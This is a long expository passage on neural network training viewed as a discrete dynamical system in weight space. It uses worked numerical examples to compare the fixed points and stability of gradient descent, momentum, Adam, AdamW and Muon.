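# Neural network training as a discrete dynamical system in weight space

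## Training as a repeated update to the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. It begins from an initial setting, usually a random one. A program measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, shifts every weight a little in the direction that should help, and repeats this from the new setting, often for many thousands of rounds. The network that Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained to tell apart species of iris in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* has 83 weights, while the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, has 1.6 trillion. Training either network is an example of what mathematicians call a discrete dynamical system, in which a rule that turns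 the current state into the next one is applied repeatedly.

### Weights, loss and gradient

It helps to treat the whole list of D weights as one object, written θ, and to picture it as a single point in a space with D dimensions, *weight space*. The *loss* L(θ) assigns a number to each point, high where the network performs badly. In the setting that Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, start from, the loss is an average over N training examples:

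L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here Φ(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between them, such as half the squared distance. L depends on the examples, so a different data set gives a different loss over the same weight space.

The *gradient* ∇L(θ) is the list of the D slopes of the loss at θ, one per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, steps the opposite way:

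θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The positive number η is the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move for a given slope. On the right-hand side, only θ(t) changes from step to step, so the formula defines a function φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ) from weight space to itself, called the *update map*. Its input is the *training state*, which is everything the next step depends on. For plain gradient descent, the training state is just the weights. Running t steps means applying φ t times to the initial weights θ(0), and the sequence θ(0), θ(1), θ(2), … is the *trajectory* of the run. Chemnitz and colleagues recommend studying the map over all of weight space, because a single trajectory shows only what happens from one starting point.

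The *Hessian* is the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. Multiplying one of the Hessian's *eigenvectors* by the Hessian only rescales it. The scaling factor is the *eigenvalue*, which equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss curves sharply upward along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue, hardly curves if the eigenvalue is near zero, and curves downward if it is negative. The largest eigenvalue is called the *sharpness*.

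### One weight in a parabolic valley

The basic effect of curvature shows up already with a single weight x and the loss L(x) = Sx²/2, an example that Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, also use. The slope at x is Sx and the curvature is S everywhere, so the update becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

Each step multiplies x by the same number, the *multiplier* 1 − ηS. With S = 10 and a start at x = 1, three learning rates give three quite different runs:

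| Step | η = 0.15 (multiplier −0.5) | η = 0.20 (multiplier −1) | η = 0.25 (multiplier −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −1 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 5.0625 |

The minimum is at x = 0 in every column, and every step moves the weight in that direction, but a step that is too long overshoots. At η = 0.15, each step carries the weight past the minimum to half its previous distance on the other side. At 0.20, the weight lands exactly as far from the minimum as it began, so the loss stays at 5. At 0.25, each step lands farther away than the last, and the loss grows from 5 to about 128 in four steps. Smaller learning rates do not overshoot. The multiplier is 0.5 at 0.05 and zero at 0.10, where one step reaches the minimum.

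Gradient descent switches from settling to diverging when the multiplier reaches −1, which happens at a curvature of S = 2/η, called the *stability threshold*. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that with many weights and a quadratic loss, each eigenvector direction behaves like a separate one-weight valley with its own multiplier. The paper's example has curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and both directions settle. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights diverge along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one. The steepest direction limits the learning rate for all the others, which is why sharpness receives attention. A real network's loss is not quadratic, so the calculation is then an approximation that holds near a given point.

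As the learning rate shrinks toward zero and the number of steps grows in proportion, the zigzag disappears and gradient descent approaches *gradient flow*, the continuous path that satisfies dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that gradient descent follows this path in straight segments of duration η, which is Euler's method. In the valley with S = 10, the flow is x(t) = e^(−10t)x(0), which approaches zero without crossing it. Over one unit of time, the flow shrinks the weight from 1 to about 0.00005, while gradient descent, taking four steps at η = 0.25, increases it to 5.06. In general, the loss changes along the flow at the rate −‖∇L(θ)‖², minus the squared length of the gradient, so it cannot rise. Gradient descent does not guarantee this. Gradient flow is still the standard continuous-time model of gradient descent, and Cohen,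 Damian and colleagues find that on neural networks most of the gap between the two develops once the sharpness reaches 2/η and the weights begin to oscillate.

Checking a large model against this threshold is hard because a full Hessian for 1.6 trillion weights would have more than 10²⁴ entries. Methods that estimate only its top eigenvalue can need hundreds of iterations and work poorly with the fast attention code that language models use, so most studies have stayed near 10 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid computing the Hessian. They try different step lengths in the direction of the next update, find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the loss would go up, and report 2/η_c. In the one-weight valley, η_c is 0.2, so 2/η_c is 10, the true curvature. For gradient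 descent with many weights, the result is, to a quadratic approximation, an average of the eigenvalues weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each, so it can be well below the sharpness but not above it. The measurement takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they have applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights.

### Noise, memory and a changing rule

Hardly anyone trains networks with gradient descent on the full data set, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues concede in the first line of a paper about exactly that. A pass over every example for each step costs too much. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small random batch B(t) instead:

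θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t); B(t))

Each batch has its own loss and therefore its own map, so every step applies a map drawn at random. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) describes a whole run as a chain of such maps. The sources of randomness it lists include the choice of batch, random alterations to the training data and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. If an experimenter fixes all of these in advance, the run is deterministic and its outcome depends only on the starting weights, but the map still changes from step to step because the batch changes.

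Momentum enlarges the state. In the version that Boris Polyak introduced in 1964, each weight has a velocity u, which retains a fraction β of its previous value:

u(t+1) = βu(t) − η∇L(θ(t))
θ(t+1) = θ(t) + u(t+1)

The state is now the pair (θ, u), twice as many numbers as before. In the valley with S = 10, take η = 0.25, β = 0.9 and a start at x = 1 with zero velocity. The first step goes to −1.5, just as in the table. The second lands exactly on x = 0, where the slope is zero, and the third goes on to 1.35, because the velocity has not died away. Nobody could predict that third step from the weight alone. (The run does settle in the end. Momentum raises the threshold for a quadratic loss to (2 + 2β)/η, by a formula that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues prove, and here that is 15.2.)

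The optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed has more memory still. It maintains two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g(t)
v(t) = β₂v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²
θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing m(t) by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v(t) by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. The state consists of the weights, both averages and the step counter t. On the first step m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so each weight with a nonzero slope moves by almost exactly 0.001, however steep the loss is. Starting from x = 1, Adam moves to 0.999 whether S is 10 or 1,000, so the multiplier 1 − ηS no longer describes the update.

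This memory matters in practice when someone switches optimizers partway through training. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes language-model runs that begin with Muon, which orthogonalizes a matrix of accumulated gradients before each step, and switch to AdamW, a form of Adam that also pulls the weights toward zero. Muon does not leave behind the averages that AdamW needs, so the experimenters had to construct a first average by blending Muon's update direction with a rescaled gradient. A different blend would have put AdamW in a different state at the same weights.

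Learning rates and data also change during a run, so the map depends on the step number. Farid gathers most of these cases into one formula:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t)P(t)∇L(θ(t); B(t))

Here P(t) is a matrix that rescales the gradient, which is the identity for plain gradient descent. With momentum, the state includes the velocity as well as the weights. With full batches and constant settings, every step applies the same map. Random batches make the map random, and a schedule for η makes it non-autonomous, meaning that it changes with time.

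The training run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-weight model, combined nearly all of this. Muon updated most of the weights and AdamW updated the rest. The learning rate rose to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, stayed there for most of the run and then fell to a tenth of that. Batches grew to 94.4 million tokens (word fragments), and training sequences lengthened from about 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek's engineers switched from dense to sparse attention partway through, and late in training they cut the coefficient of one loss term from 0.3 to 0.1.

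*DeepSeek-V4* reports sudden spikes in the loss during training. Rolling the run back to an earlier state helped for a while, but the spikes returned. One remedy that worked changed the update map itself. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token to 6 of 384 specialist subnetworks, and for a time after a spike, the program chooses those subnetworks using weights from some steps earlier. During that period, the current weights and the optimizer's averages are not enough to determine the next step, so the state must also include the old weights or the choices already computed from them. The paper leaves open why the remedy works.

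### A map that nobody writes out

The update map for the parabolic valley can be written in one line. For a network, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa describe the training algorithm as defining the dynamics implicitly. The architecture fixes Φ, the data turn Φ into a loss, and the optimizer turns the loss into a map, which the software evaluates only at the run's current weights. In *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020) count a full pass through the data as one application of the map. They describe the map as a black box inside the training framework, so they track measurable quantities such as the loss over time instead of analyzing the map directly.

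The difficulty is that a run evaluates the map only at the points it passes through, which are a tiny sample of weight space. Finding out where another starting point leads usually means training from there too. A single evaluation is not the obstacle, since Kingma and Ba note that computing all the slopes takes about as much work as computing the loss itself.

### Where the loss is low, and where the weights go

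Where the loss is low in weight space depends on the data and the architecture, but where the update rule takes the weights also depends on the optimizer, its settings and the starting state. Saying that training "minimizes the loss" conflates the two. The three runs in the table above use the same loss, which has one minimum, but only one run reaches it.

A network's loss is rarely low at only one point. Suppose there are N examples, the network has q outputs, and the number of weights, D, is larger than qN. Then the weight settings that fit every example perfectly, if there are any, typically form a surface of dimension D − qN, as Chemnitz and colleagues explain. Even the two-weight loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² is zero along the entire curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. Every point on that curve has the same loss, so which one a run reaches depends on the dynamics.

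In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of optimizer affects the solution a network reaches, and that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. With Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, the network retained what it had learned from the earlier versions better than with SGD or AdamW, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions, even from identical initial weights. They present such cases as closer to thought experiments than to proof.

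*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that SGD solutions cluster near a common center in fairly flat regions of weight space, while solutions from L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients, lie farther out in sharper regions. The contrast is strongest where L-BFGS continued to a much lower loss than SGD, so part of it may reflect how far each run lowered the loss, not only the direction it took.

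A cleaner test changes only the update map and keeps the loss the same. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of networks that forecast financial time series, took a network trained with SGD whose curvature had leveled off, and resumed training from its saved weights and optimizer state with a learning rate ten times smaller. The curvature began to rise again. If the weights had been jittering around the bottom of a fixed quadratic valley, smaller steps would have reduced the jitter without changing the curvature. In this case, the step size had been holding the weights where they were, and the plateau was not evidence that they had reached a minimum. Some other combinations of network and optimizer responded weakly or not at all.

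## Stationary points of the loss and fixed points of the update

A *stationary point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. A *fixed point* is a training state that the update map leaves unchanged. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* describes as an intuition the idea that a minimum of the loss is also a fixed point of the training dynamics, and cautions that this may not always hold. Whether it holds depends on the update rule, because stationary points are determined by the loss alone, while fixed points are determined by the whole rule.

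### Gradient descent and momentum

For full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the fixed points of the update are exactly the stationary points of the loss, as Regis and Chewi (2026) state in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. The step is −η∇L(θ) and η is positive, so the step is zero exactly when the gradient is. The fixed points therefore don't depend on the learning rate. In the parabolic valley with S = 10, for example, x = 0 is a fixed point even at η = 0.25, where the run from x = 1 diverged. The learning rate does affect whether a fixed point attracts nearby weights.

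Stationary points also include undesirable places for training to stop. The loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² has zero gradient along its curve of minima and also at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where the loss is 1. The origin is a saddle: the loss falls in some directions from it and rises in others, but a run that starts exactly there never moves.

With momentum, a fixed point requires both the weights and the velocity u to stay the same. The weights stay the same only if the new velocity is zero, and the velocity then stays the same only if the old one was zero too. In that case the new velocity is just −η∇L(θ), so the gradient must also be zero. A stationary point with nonzero velocity is therefore not a fixed point, which is why the earlier momentum run passed through x = 0 without stopping. The weights can also stay the same for one step where the gradient is not zero. In the same valley, with η = 0.25 and β = 0.9,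 a weight at x = 0.36 with velocity 1 stays there for one step, because the retained velocity of 0.9 cancels the gradient term of 0.9. On the next step it moves to −0.54.

Full-batch Adam is at a fixed point only when the gradient and both running averages are zero. Its step counter keeps increasing, but this affects only the correction for early steps. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves, under suitable assumptions, that Adam without minibatch noise converges to a stationary point of the loss.

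### Minibatches and exact fitting

Under minibatch SGD, a fixed point must be fixed under every batch's update map, so the gradient of every possible batch must be zero there. If batches contain fewer than all N examples, swapping one example in a batch for another must leave the batch gradient at zero, so the two examples have equal gradients. This holds for any pair, so all N gradients are equal, and since they add up to zero, each one is zero.

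A minimum of the average loss usually fails this test. With one weight x and two training examples, whose losses are (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, the average loss is lowest at x = 0, where the two slopes are −1 and +1. With one example per batch and η = 0.1, SGD moves from x = 0 to either 0.1 or −0.1 on the first step, and it never settles. In the long run its root-mean-square distance from the minimum is 0.23, or 0.07 if η is 0.01. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) cites the general result that SGD with a constant learning rate approaches only a neighborhood of the stationary points, and that this neighborhood is larger when the gradients are noisier.

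If a network reproduces every target exactly, each example's squared error is zero, its lowest possible value, so each example's gradient is individually zero. Chemnitz and colleagues point out that such weights are fixed points for every minibatch, while in general even a global minimum need not be one. A network with fewer than qN weights, where q is the number of outputs, typically has no exact fit, and SGD with a constant learning rate then typically has no fixed point.

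### Learning rates that shrink too fast

The standard remedy for minibatch noise is to lower the learning rate η during training, but lowering it too quickly stops the weights before they reach a stationary point. For example, suppose full-gradient descent on the loss (x − 1)²/2 starts at x = 0, with a learning rate that begins at 0.1 and halves after every step. The weight converges to about 0.187, where the slope is still about −0.81. This limit depends on the starting point and the first learning rate, and it is not a fixed point of gradient descent at any positive η. As η goes to zero, however, the update map approaches the identity, which leaves every point unchanged.

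Whether the weights can converge to a non-stationary point depends on the sum of the learning rates. The total distance the weights travel is at most the sum of η(t)‖∇L(θ(t))‖. If the learning rates have a finite sum, as any geometrically shrinking sequence does, and the gradient stays bounded, then the weights must converge, though not necessarily to a stationary point. If the sum is infinite, full-batch gradient descent cannot converge to a point with a nonzero gradient, because the steps near such a point would all have almost the same direction and would together move the weights arbitrarily far.

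Convergence can be slow even when the learning rates sum to infinity. With η(t) = 0.1/(t + 1), the weight in the example approaches 1 but is still 0.24 short of it after a million steps. Because a training run has finitely many steps, a loss curve that flattens while the learning rate falls is weak evidence of a stationary point. The size of the full gradient is a better test.

### Why minibatch Adam can miss the minimum

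When the learning rate shrinks slowly enough, SGD does reach the minimum of the two-example loss above. Adam does not do this in general. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) introduced the *Adam vector field* to describe where it goes instead. For each weight, the field is the average step that Adam would take at θ, apart from the learning rate:

f(θ) = −E[m / (√v + ε)]

Here m and v are Adam's running averages after a long history of random batches, with every gradient taken at the same θ, and E is the average over those histories. Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing prove in *ODE approximation for the Adam algorithm* (2025) that if minibatch Adam converges as its learning rate shrinks to zero, the limit must be a zero of this field. Such a point is generally not a zero of the gradient, because each batch enters both m and √v, so a rare, large gradient also increases the number that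 divides it.

As an extreme case, suppose the loss is (x − X)², where the data value X is −1 with probability 1/11 and 0.1 with probability 10/11. The mean of X is zero, so the average loss is lowest at x = 0. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 removes Adam's memory of past gradients, and if ε is negligible, each gradient is divided by its own size, so every step has length η. At x = 0, ten batches out of eleven move the weight toward 0.1, and the eleventh moves it toward −1 by the same amount. The weight therefore drifts to 0.1, the median of the data, and stays there if the learning rate shrinks.

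A longer memory makes √v steadier and reduces the error without removing it. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this loss and data that take two values, Adam converges to the minimum for every batch size if and only if the distribution is symmetric, meaning that the two values are equally likely. The learning rates shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so the schedule does not cause the failure in the asymmetric case. For a wider class of bowl-shaped losses, the paper also shows that if a run stays bounded and the batch size M is large enough, the remaining error is at most a constant times (1 − β₂)/M. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 reduces that bound by a factor of 50. The shift can therefore be very small in practice, and the theorem is useful mainly because it shows that Adam can converge to a point where the gradient is not zero.

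Minibatch Adam may not converge if its learning rate does not shrink to zero. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves this for the problems it treats when the batch size stays bounded. Exact fitting helps Adam converge. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* shows that Adam reaches exact stationary points under a condition that makes every example's gradient vanish wherever the full gradient does. Dereich, Jentzen and Kassing prove that, in the exact-fit setting, an Adam run with shrinking steps converges to the global minima if it keeps returning to their neighborhood.

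### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each step, in proportion to its size. With a decay coefficient λ, gradient descent becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(∇L(θ(t)) + λθ(t))

and a fixed point must satisfy ∇L(θ) = −λθ. For the loss (x − 1)²/2 with λ = 0.5, this means x − 1 = −0.5x, so x = 2/3. The loss is stationary at x = 1, but the decay term there is 0.5 and nothing balances it. At x = 2/3, the slope of −1/3 and the decay term of 1/3 cancel. For gradient descent, this point is also the minimum of L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²/2, so the intuition survives if that sum replaces L. A plot of L alone will show training at rest on a slope.

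With weight decay, an exact fit is also generally no longer a fixed point of SGD, because every example's gradient is zero there but the decay still moves any nonzero weight. A point is fixed only if every example has the same gradient, −λθ, which in most networks would happen only by coincidence.

### AdamW and Muon

AdamW divides the gradient by its recent size, as Adam does, but leaves the decay term undivided. Suppose the weights are at rest and one of them, x, has slope g. Then m = g and v = g², and the weight stays at rest only if

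g / (|g| + ε) = −λx

With a tiny ε, the left side is close to +1 or −1 unless g is nearly zero. One possibility is that x is close to ±1/λ, where the decay term can balance a slope of any ordinary size. The other is that g is about as small as ε. For the loss (x − 1)²/2, the fixed points differ clearly from those of gradient descent:

| Decay coefficient λ | Gradient descent with decay | AdamW (ε = 10⁻⁸) |
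|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

At λ = 0.5, the size limit 1/λ is 2, so the minimum at x = 1 is within the limit and the decay hardly shifts the fixed point. At λ = 2, the limit is 0.5, and the weight stops at 0.5.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove the general version for full-batch training. They assume that β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1 and that the learning rates never increase and have an infinite sum. If the weights converge, the limit is then a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem: minimize L(θ) while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. A KKT point is the counterpart of a stationary point for a problem with constraints. Here it means that each weight either has zero slope or sits at ±1/λ with the loss still falling in the outward direction. For weights within the limits, one equation covers both cases:

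−λ Σᵢ θᵢgᵢ = Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the slope for weight i. Since no |λθᵢ| exceeds 1, no term on the left can exceed the matching term on the right, so the two sums agree only if every pair of terms does.

The size limit follows from the form of the step. If the divided gradient is exactly s = ±1, then

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(t) + ηλ(−s/λ)

When ηλ is below 1, the new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and one end of the interval from −1/λ to 1/λ, so a weight inside the interval stays there. Xie and Li identify this update as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimizing a function within a bounded region. At each step, the algorithm uses the current gradient to make a linear approximation of the function, finds the extreme point of the region where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there.

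However, a KKT point is not always a fixed point of a single step. Under the simplified sign rule with λ = 0.5, a step from just below x = 1 moves the weight up by about 0.5η, and a step from just above moves it down by about 1.5η. The weight moves back and forth across the minimum, with roughly three steps up for each step down, and settles only as η shrinks. Xie and Li therefore use the average of the past steps in their proof, which must equal −λθ in the limit even if the individual steps never do.

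They tested the size limit on a small two-layer transformer, trained on newspaper text with full batches and decay coefficients of 1 and 2. With β₁ = β₂, or with 0.9 and 0.95, AdamW's largest weight stayed within the limit, while plain Adam's kept growing. With the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, AdamW exceeded the limit. When β₁ and β₂ differ, the theory guarantees the limit only if λη is much smaller than 1 − β₂. In this run 1 − β₂ was 0.001 and the learning rate η was constant at about 0.003, so the condition did not hold. The theorem describes where AdamW can converge, and a run with standard settings may not have converged yet.

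Muon applies a similar idea to whole matrices. The *singular values* of a layer's gradient matrix G are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Muon's orthogonalization sets the nonzero singular values to 1, which for a 1 × 1 matrix means taking the sign. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon with weight decay minimizes L subject to the constraint that each weight matrix's largest singular value is at most 1/λ, so it does not minimize the original loss either. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang (2025) with showing that Muon with weight decay is also a Frank–Wolfe method.

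Limiting singular values is different from limiting individual weights. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1.8, and λ = 0.5. The entries are below 1/λ = 2, so AdamW can converge to the target. But the target's largest singular value is 3.6, and Muon must reduce it to 2, which makes every entry 1. Gradient descent with the same decay converges to a matrix whose entries are all 1.2.

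Chen and colleagues prove convergence to the KKT points, instead of assuming it, for learning rates that stay below 1/λ and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. They also bound how far Muon is from satisfying the KKT condition after T steps. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√T, and the other, which comes from minibatch noise, shrinks only with larger batches.

### Losses with no stationary point

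Some losses have no stationary point for training to reach. Consider L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), the penalty that a classifier with one weight pays on one example. Its slope, −1/(1 + eʷ), is never zero. Gradient descent with η = 1 from w = 0 keeps increasing the weight:

| Steps | w | log(steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

For large w, each step adds about e^(−w), so eʷ grows by about 1 per step and w is close to log t. By step 10,000 the loss and the step length are both about 0.0001. Training would look finished on a plot of either, but w keeps growing without bound.

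The same thing happens with many weights when the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weight vector a puts every training example on the correct side. At any w, moving in the direction a lowers the penalty on every example, so the gradient cannot be zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that the length of w grows like log t while its direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The direction converges very slowly, with a general error bound proportional to log log t / log t, which falls only from 0.24 at ten thousand steps to 0.19 at a million. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss will increase logarithmically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, where the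 exact fits are at finite weights and training can reach one of them.

Deep networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, have the same problem. If a network ends in a linear layer, no weights that classify the whole training set correctly can be a stationary point of this loss. When the correct class already has the highest score on every training example, multiplying the last layer's parameters by slightly more than 1 widens the gap between its score and the others and lowers the loss, so the gradient is not zero.

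Weight decay brings back a finite fixed point. In the one-weight example with λ = 0.01, gradient descent has one at w = 3.36. For AdamW, the fixed point is at the limit 1/λ, or w = 100, if ε is zero. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the slope falls below ε beyond about w = 18, and the fixed point is at w = 19.8. Xie and Li's theorem omits ε, and this omission changes the fixed point when slopes are this small.

### Normalization layers with weight decay

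Many networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before such a layer doesn't change the network's output. Xie and Li, reviewing earlier work, note that only the direction of these weights matters and that weight decay changes their effective learning rate.

The loss for such weights satisfies L(cθ) = L(θ) for every positive c, so the gradient is perpendicular to θ. Doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so at length r = ‖θ‖ the gradient has length G/r, where G is its length at r = 1. Without decay, each stationary direction gives a ray of fixed points. With decay, a fixed point would need ∇L(θ) = −λθ. The left side is perpendicular to θ and the right side is parallel to it, so both would have to be zero. This is possible only at θ = 0, where the direction is undefined, so gradient descent with decay has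 no fixed point for these weights.

The length can still reach a balance. By Pythagoras's theorem, one step changes it according to

r(t+1)² = (1 − ηλ)²r(t)² + η²G²/r(t)²

Decay shortens the weights, and the perpendicular gradient step lengthens them. If G stays roughly constant, as it can when minibatch noise keeps the gradient from vanishing, the two effects cancel near r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). The length then stays roughly constant, but each step still turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, regardless of G. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree.

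If G falls toward zero, weight decay shrinks the weight norm r, which increases the effective learning rate for the direction, η/r². In practice, this tends to continue until the steps are large enough to change the direction again. Weights at an exactly stationary direction would keep that direction but shrink toward zero without ever reaching a fixed point.

### Conditions by update rule

In the table, g is the gradient for a single weight x, and G and W are a layer's gradient and weight matrices. Learning rates are positive, and minibatches are smaller than the full training set.

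| Update rule | Condition for a fixed point | Relation to stationary points of L |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ∇L(θ) = 0 | The same points, at any constant η |
| Gradient descent with momentum | ∇L(θ) = 0 and u = 0 | The same weights, with no stored velocity |
| Full-batch Adam | ∇L(θ) = 0 and both averages zero | The same weights, with empty averages |
| Minibatch SGD | Every example's gradient is zero | Only some of them, including exact fits |
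| Minibatch Adam | Every example's gradient is zero and both averages are zero | With shrinking η, it can converge to other points, where the Adam vector field is zero |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | ∇L(θ) = −λθ | Stationary points of L + λ‖θ‖²/2 instead |
| Minibatch SGD with weight decay | Every example's gradient is −λθ | Usually no such point |
| Full-batch AdamW | g divided by its size plus ε equals −λx, for every weight | Limits are KKT points with weights between −1/λ and 1/λ, if ε is negligible |
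| Muon with weight decay | G, with its nonzero singular values set to 1, equals −λW | Limits are KKT points with singular values of W up to 1/λ |
| Gradient descent with geometrically shrinking η | ∇L(θ) = 0 | The weights can halt at points that are not stationary |
| Gradient descent with weight decay, before a normalization layer | None | Length can balance while direction keeps turning |

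## Linear stability: which fixed points attract the weights

Every stationary point of the loss is a fixed point of gradient descent, but at some of them even the smallest displacement grows, so in practice a run never ends there. A linear approximation of the update map near a fixed point is usually enough to tell whether that point attracts the weights.

### The linearized update

Suppose θ* is a stationary point and the weights sit at θ* + δ, where δ is a small displacement. The gradient at θ* is zero, so the gradient at θ* + δ is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian at θ*. One step of gradient descent then gives

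δ(t+1) ≈ δ(t) − ηHδ(t) = (I − ηH)δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix. The approximation gets better as δ gets smaller. It is equivalent to treating the loss as a quadratic, but Chemnitz and colleagues prefer to linearize the map because the method carries over more easily to minibatch training, where the map is random.

H is symmetric, so it has D perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues λ. The matrix I − ηH has the same eigenvectors, and each step multiplies the displacement along each of them by 1 − ηλ. This is the multiplier from the one-weight valley, now with one copy for every direction:

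| Curvature λ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | Small displacement in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Above 1 | Grows, staying on one side |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same, to first order |
| Between 0 and 1/η | Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks, staying on one side |
| 1/η | 0 | Disappears in one step, to first order |
| Between 1/η and 2/η | Between −1 and 0 | Shrinks, switching sides |
| 2/η | −1 | Switches sides at the same distance, to first order |
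| Above 2/η | Below −1 | Grows, switching sides |

If every multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, all small displacements shrink to zero and θ* attracts all nearby weights. A single multiplier above 1 or below −1 makes θ* unstable, because nearly every displacement has some component in the growing direction. If a multiplier is exactly 1 or −1 and none is larger in absolute value, stability depends on the higher-order terms that the linear approximation drops. For example, the loss x⁴/4 has zero curvature at its minimum, so the multiplier there is 1. Gradient descent still converges to the minimum from nearby, but the distance after t steps shrinks as about 1/√(2ηt) instead of geometrically.

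The linear test can therefore confirm that a minimum attracts the weights only if all its curvatures are between 0 and 2/η. A saddle or maximum with a direction of negative curvature fails the test at every positive learning rate, because 1 − ηλ is above 1 in that direction. Lowering the learning rate can turn a repelling minimum into an attracting one, but it only slows the weights' escape from such a saddle or maximum.

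Because the multipliers are real, they can leave the stable range only through 1 or −1. Raising η at a given minimum lowers every multiplier in a direction of positive curvature, so the minimum loses stability through −1, when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Just past that point, the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other, which can produce period-two orbits. A multiplier can leave through 1 only if a curvature falls below zero. Changing the learning rate can't cause that, but changing the loss can, for instance by changing the training data.

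### Two weights with a curve of minima

A loss with two weights shows most of what happens in larger networks. Call the weights u and v (this u is not the velocity from the momentum equations) and let

L(u, v) = (uv − 1)²/2

This is half of the loss (1 − θ₁θ₂)² that appeared earlier, and it is what a network with two weights in a row and no nonlinearity pays for failing to map the input 1 to the output 1. Gradient descent changes both weights in proportion to the error uv − 1:

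u(t+1) = u(t) − η(u(t)v(t) − 1)v(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) − η(u(t)v(t) − 1)u(t)

Every point with uv = 1 has zero loss. The Hessian there has diagonal entries v² and u², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, u² + v², which is the sharpness. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is tangent to the curve of minima, and the eigenvector for the sharpness is (v, u), perpendicular to the curve.

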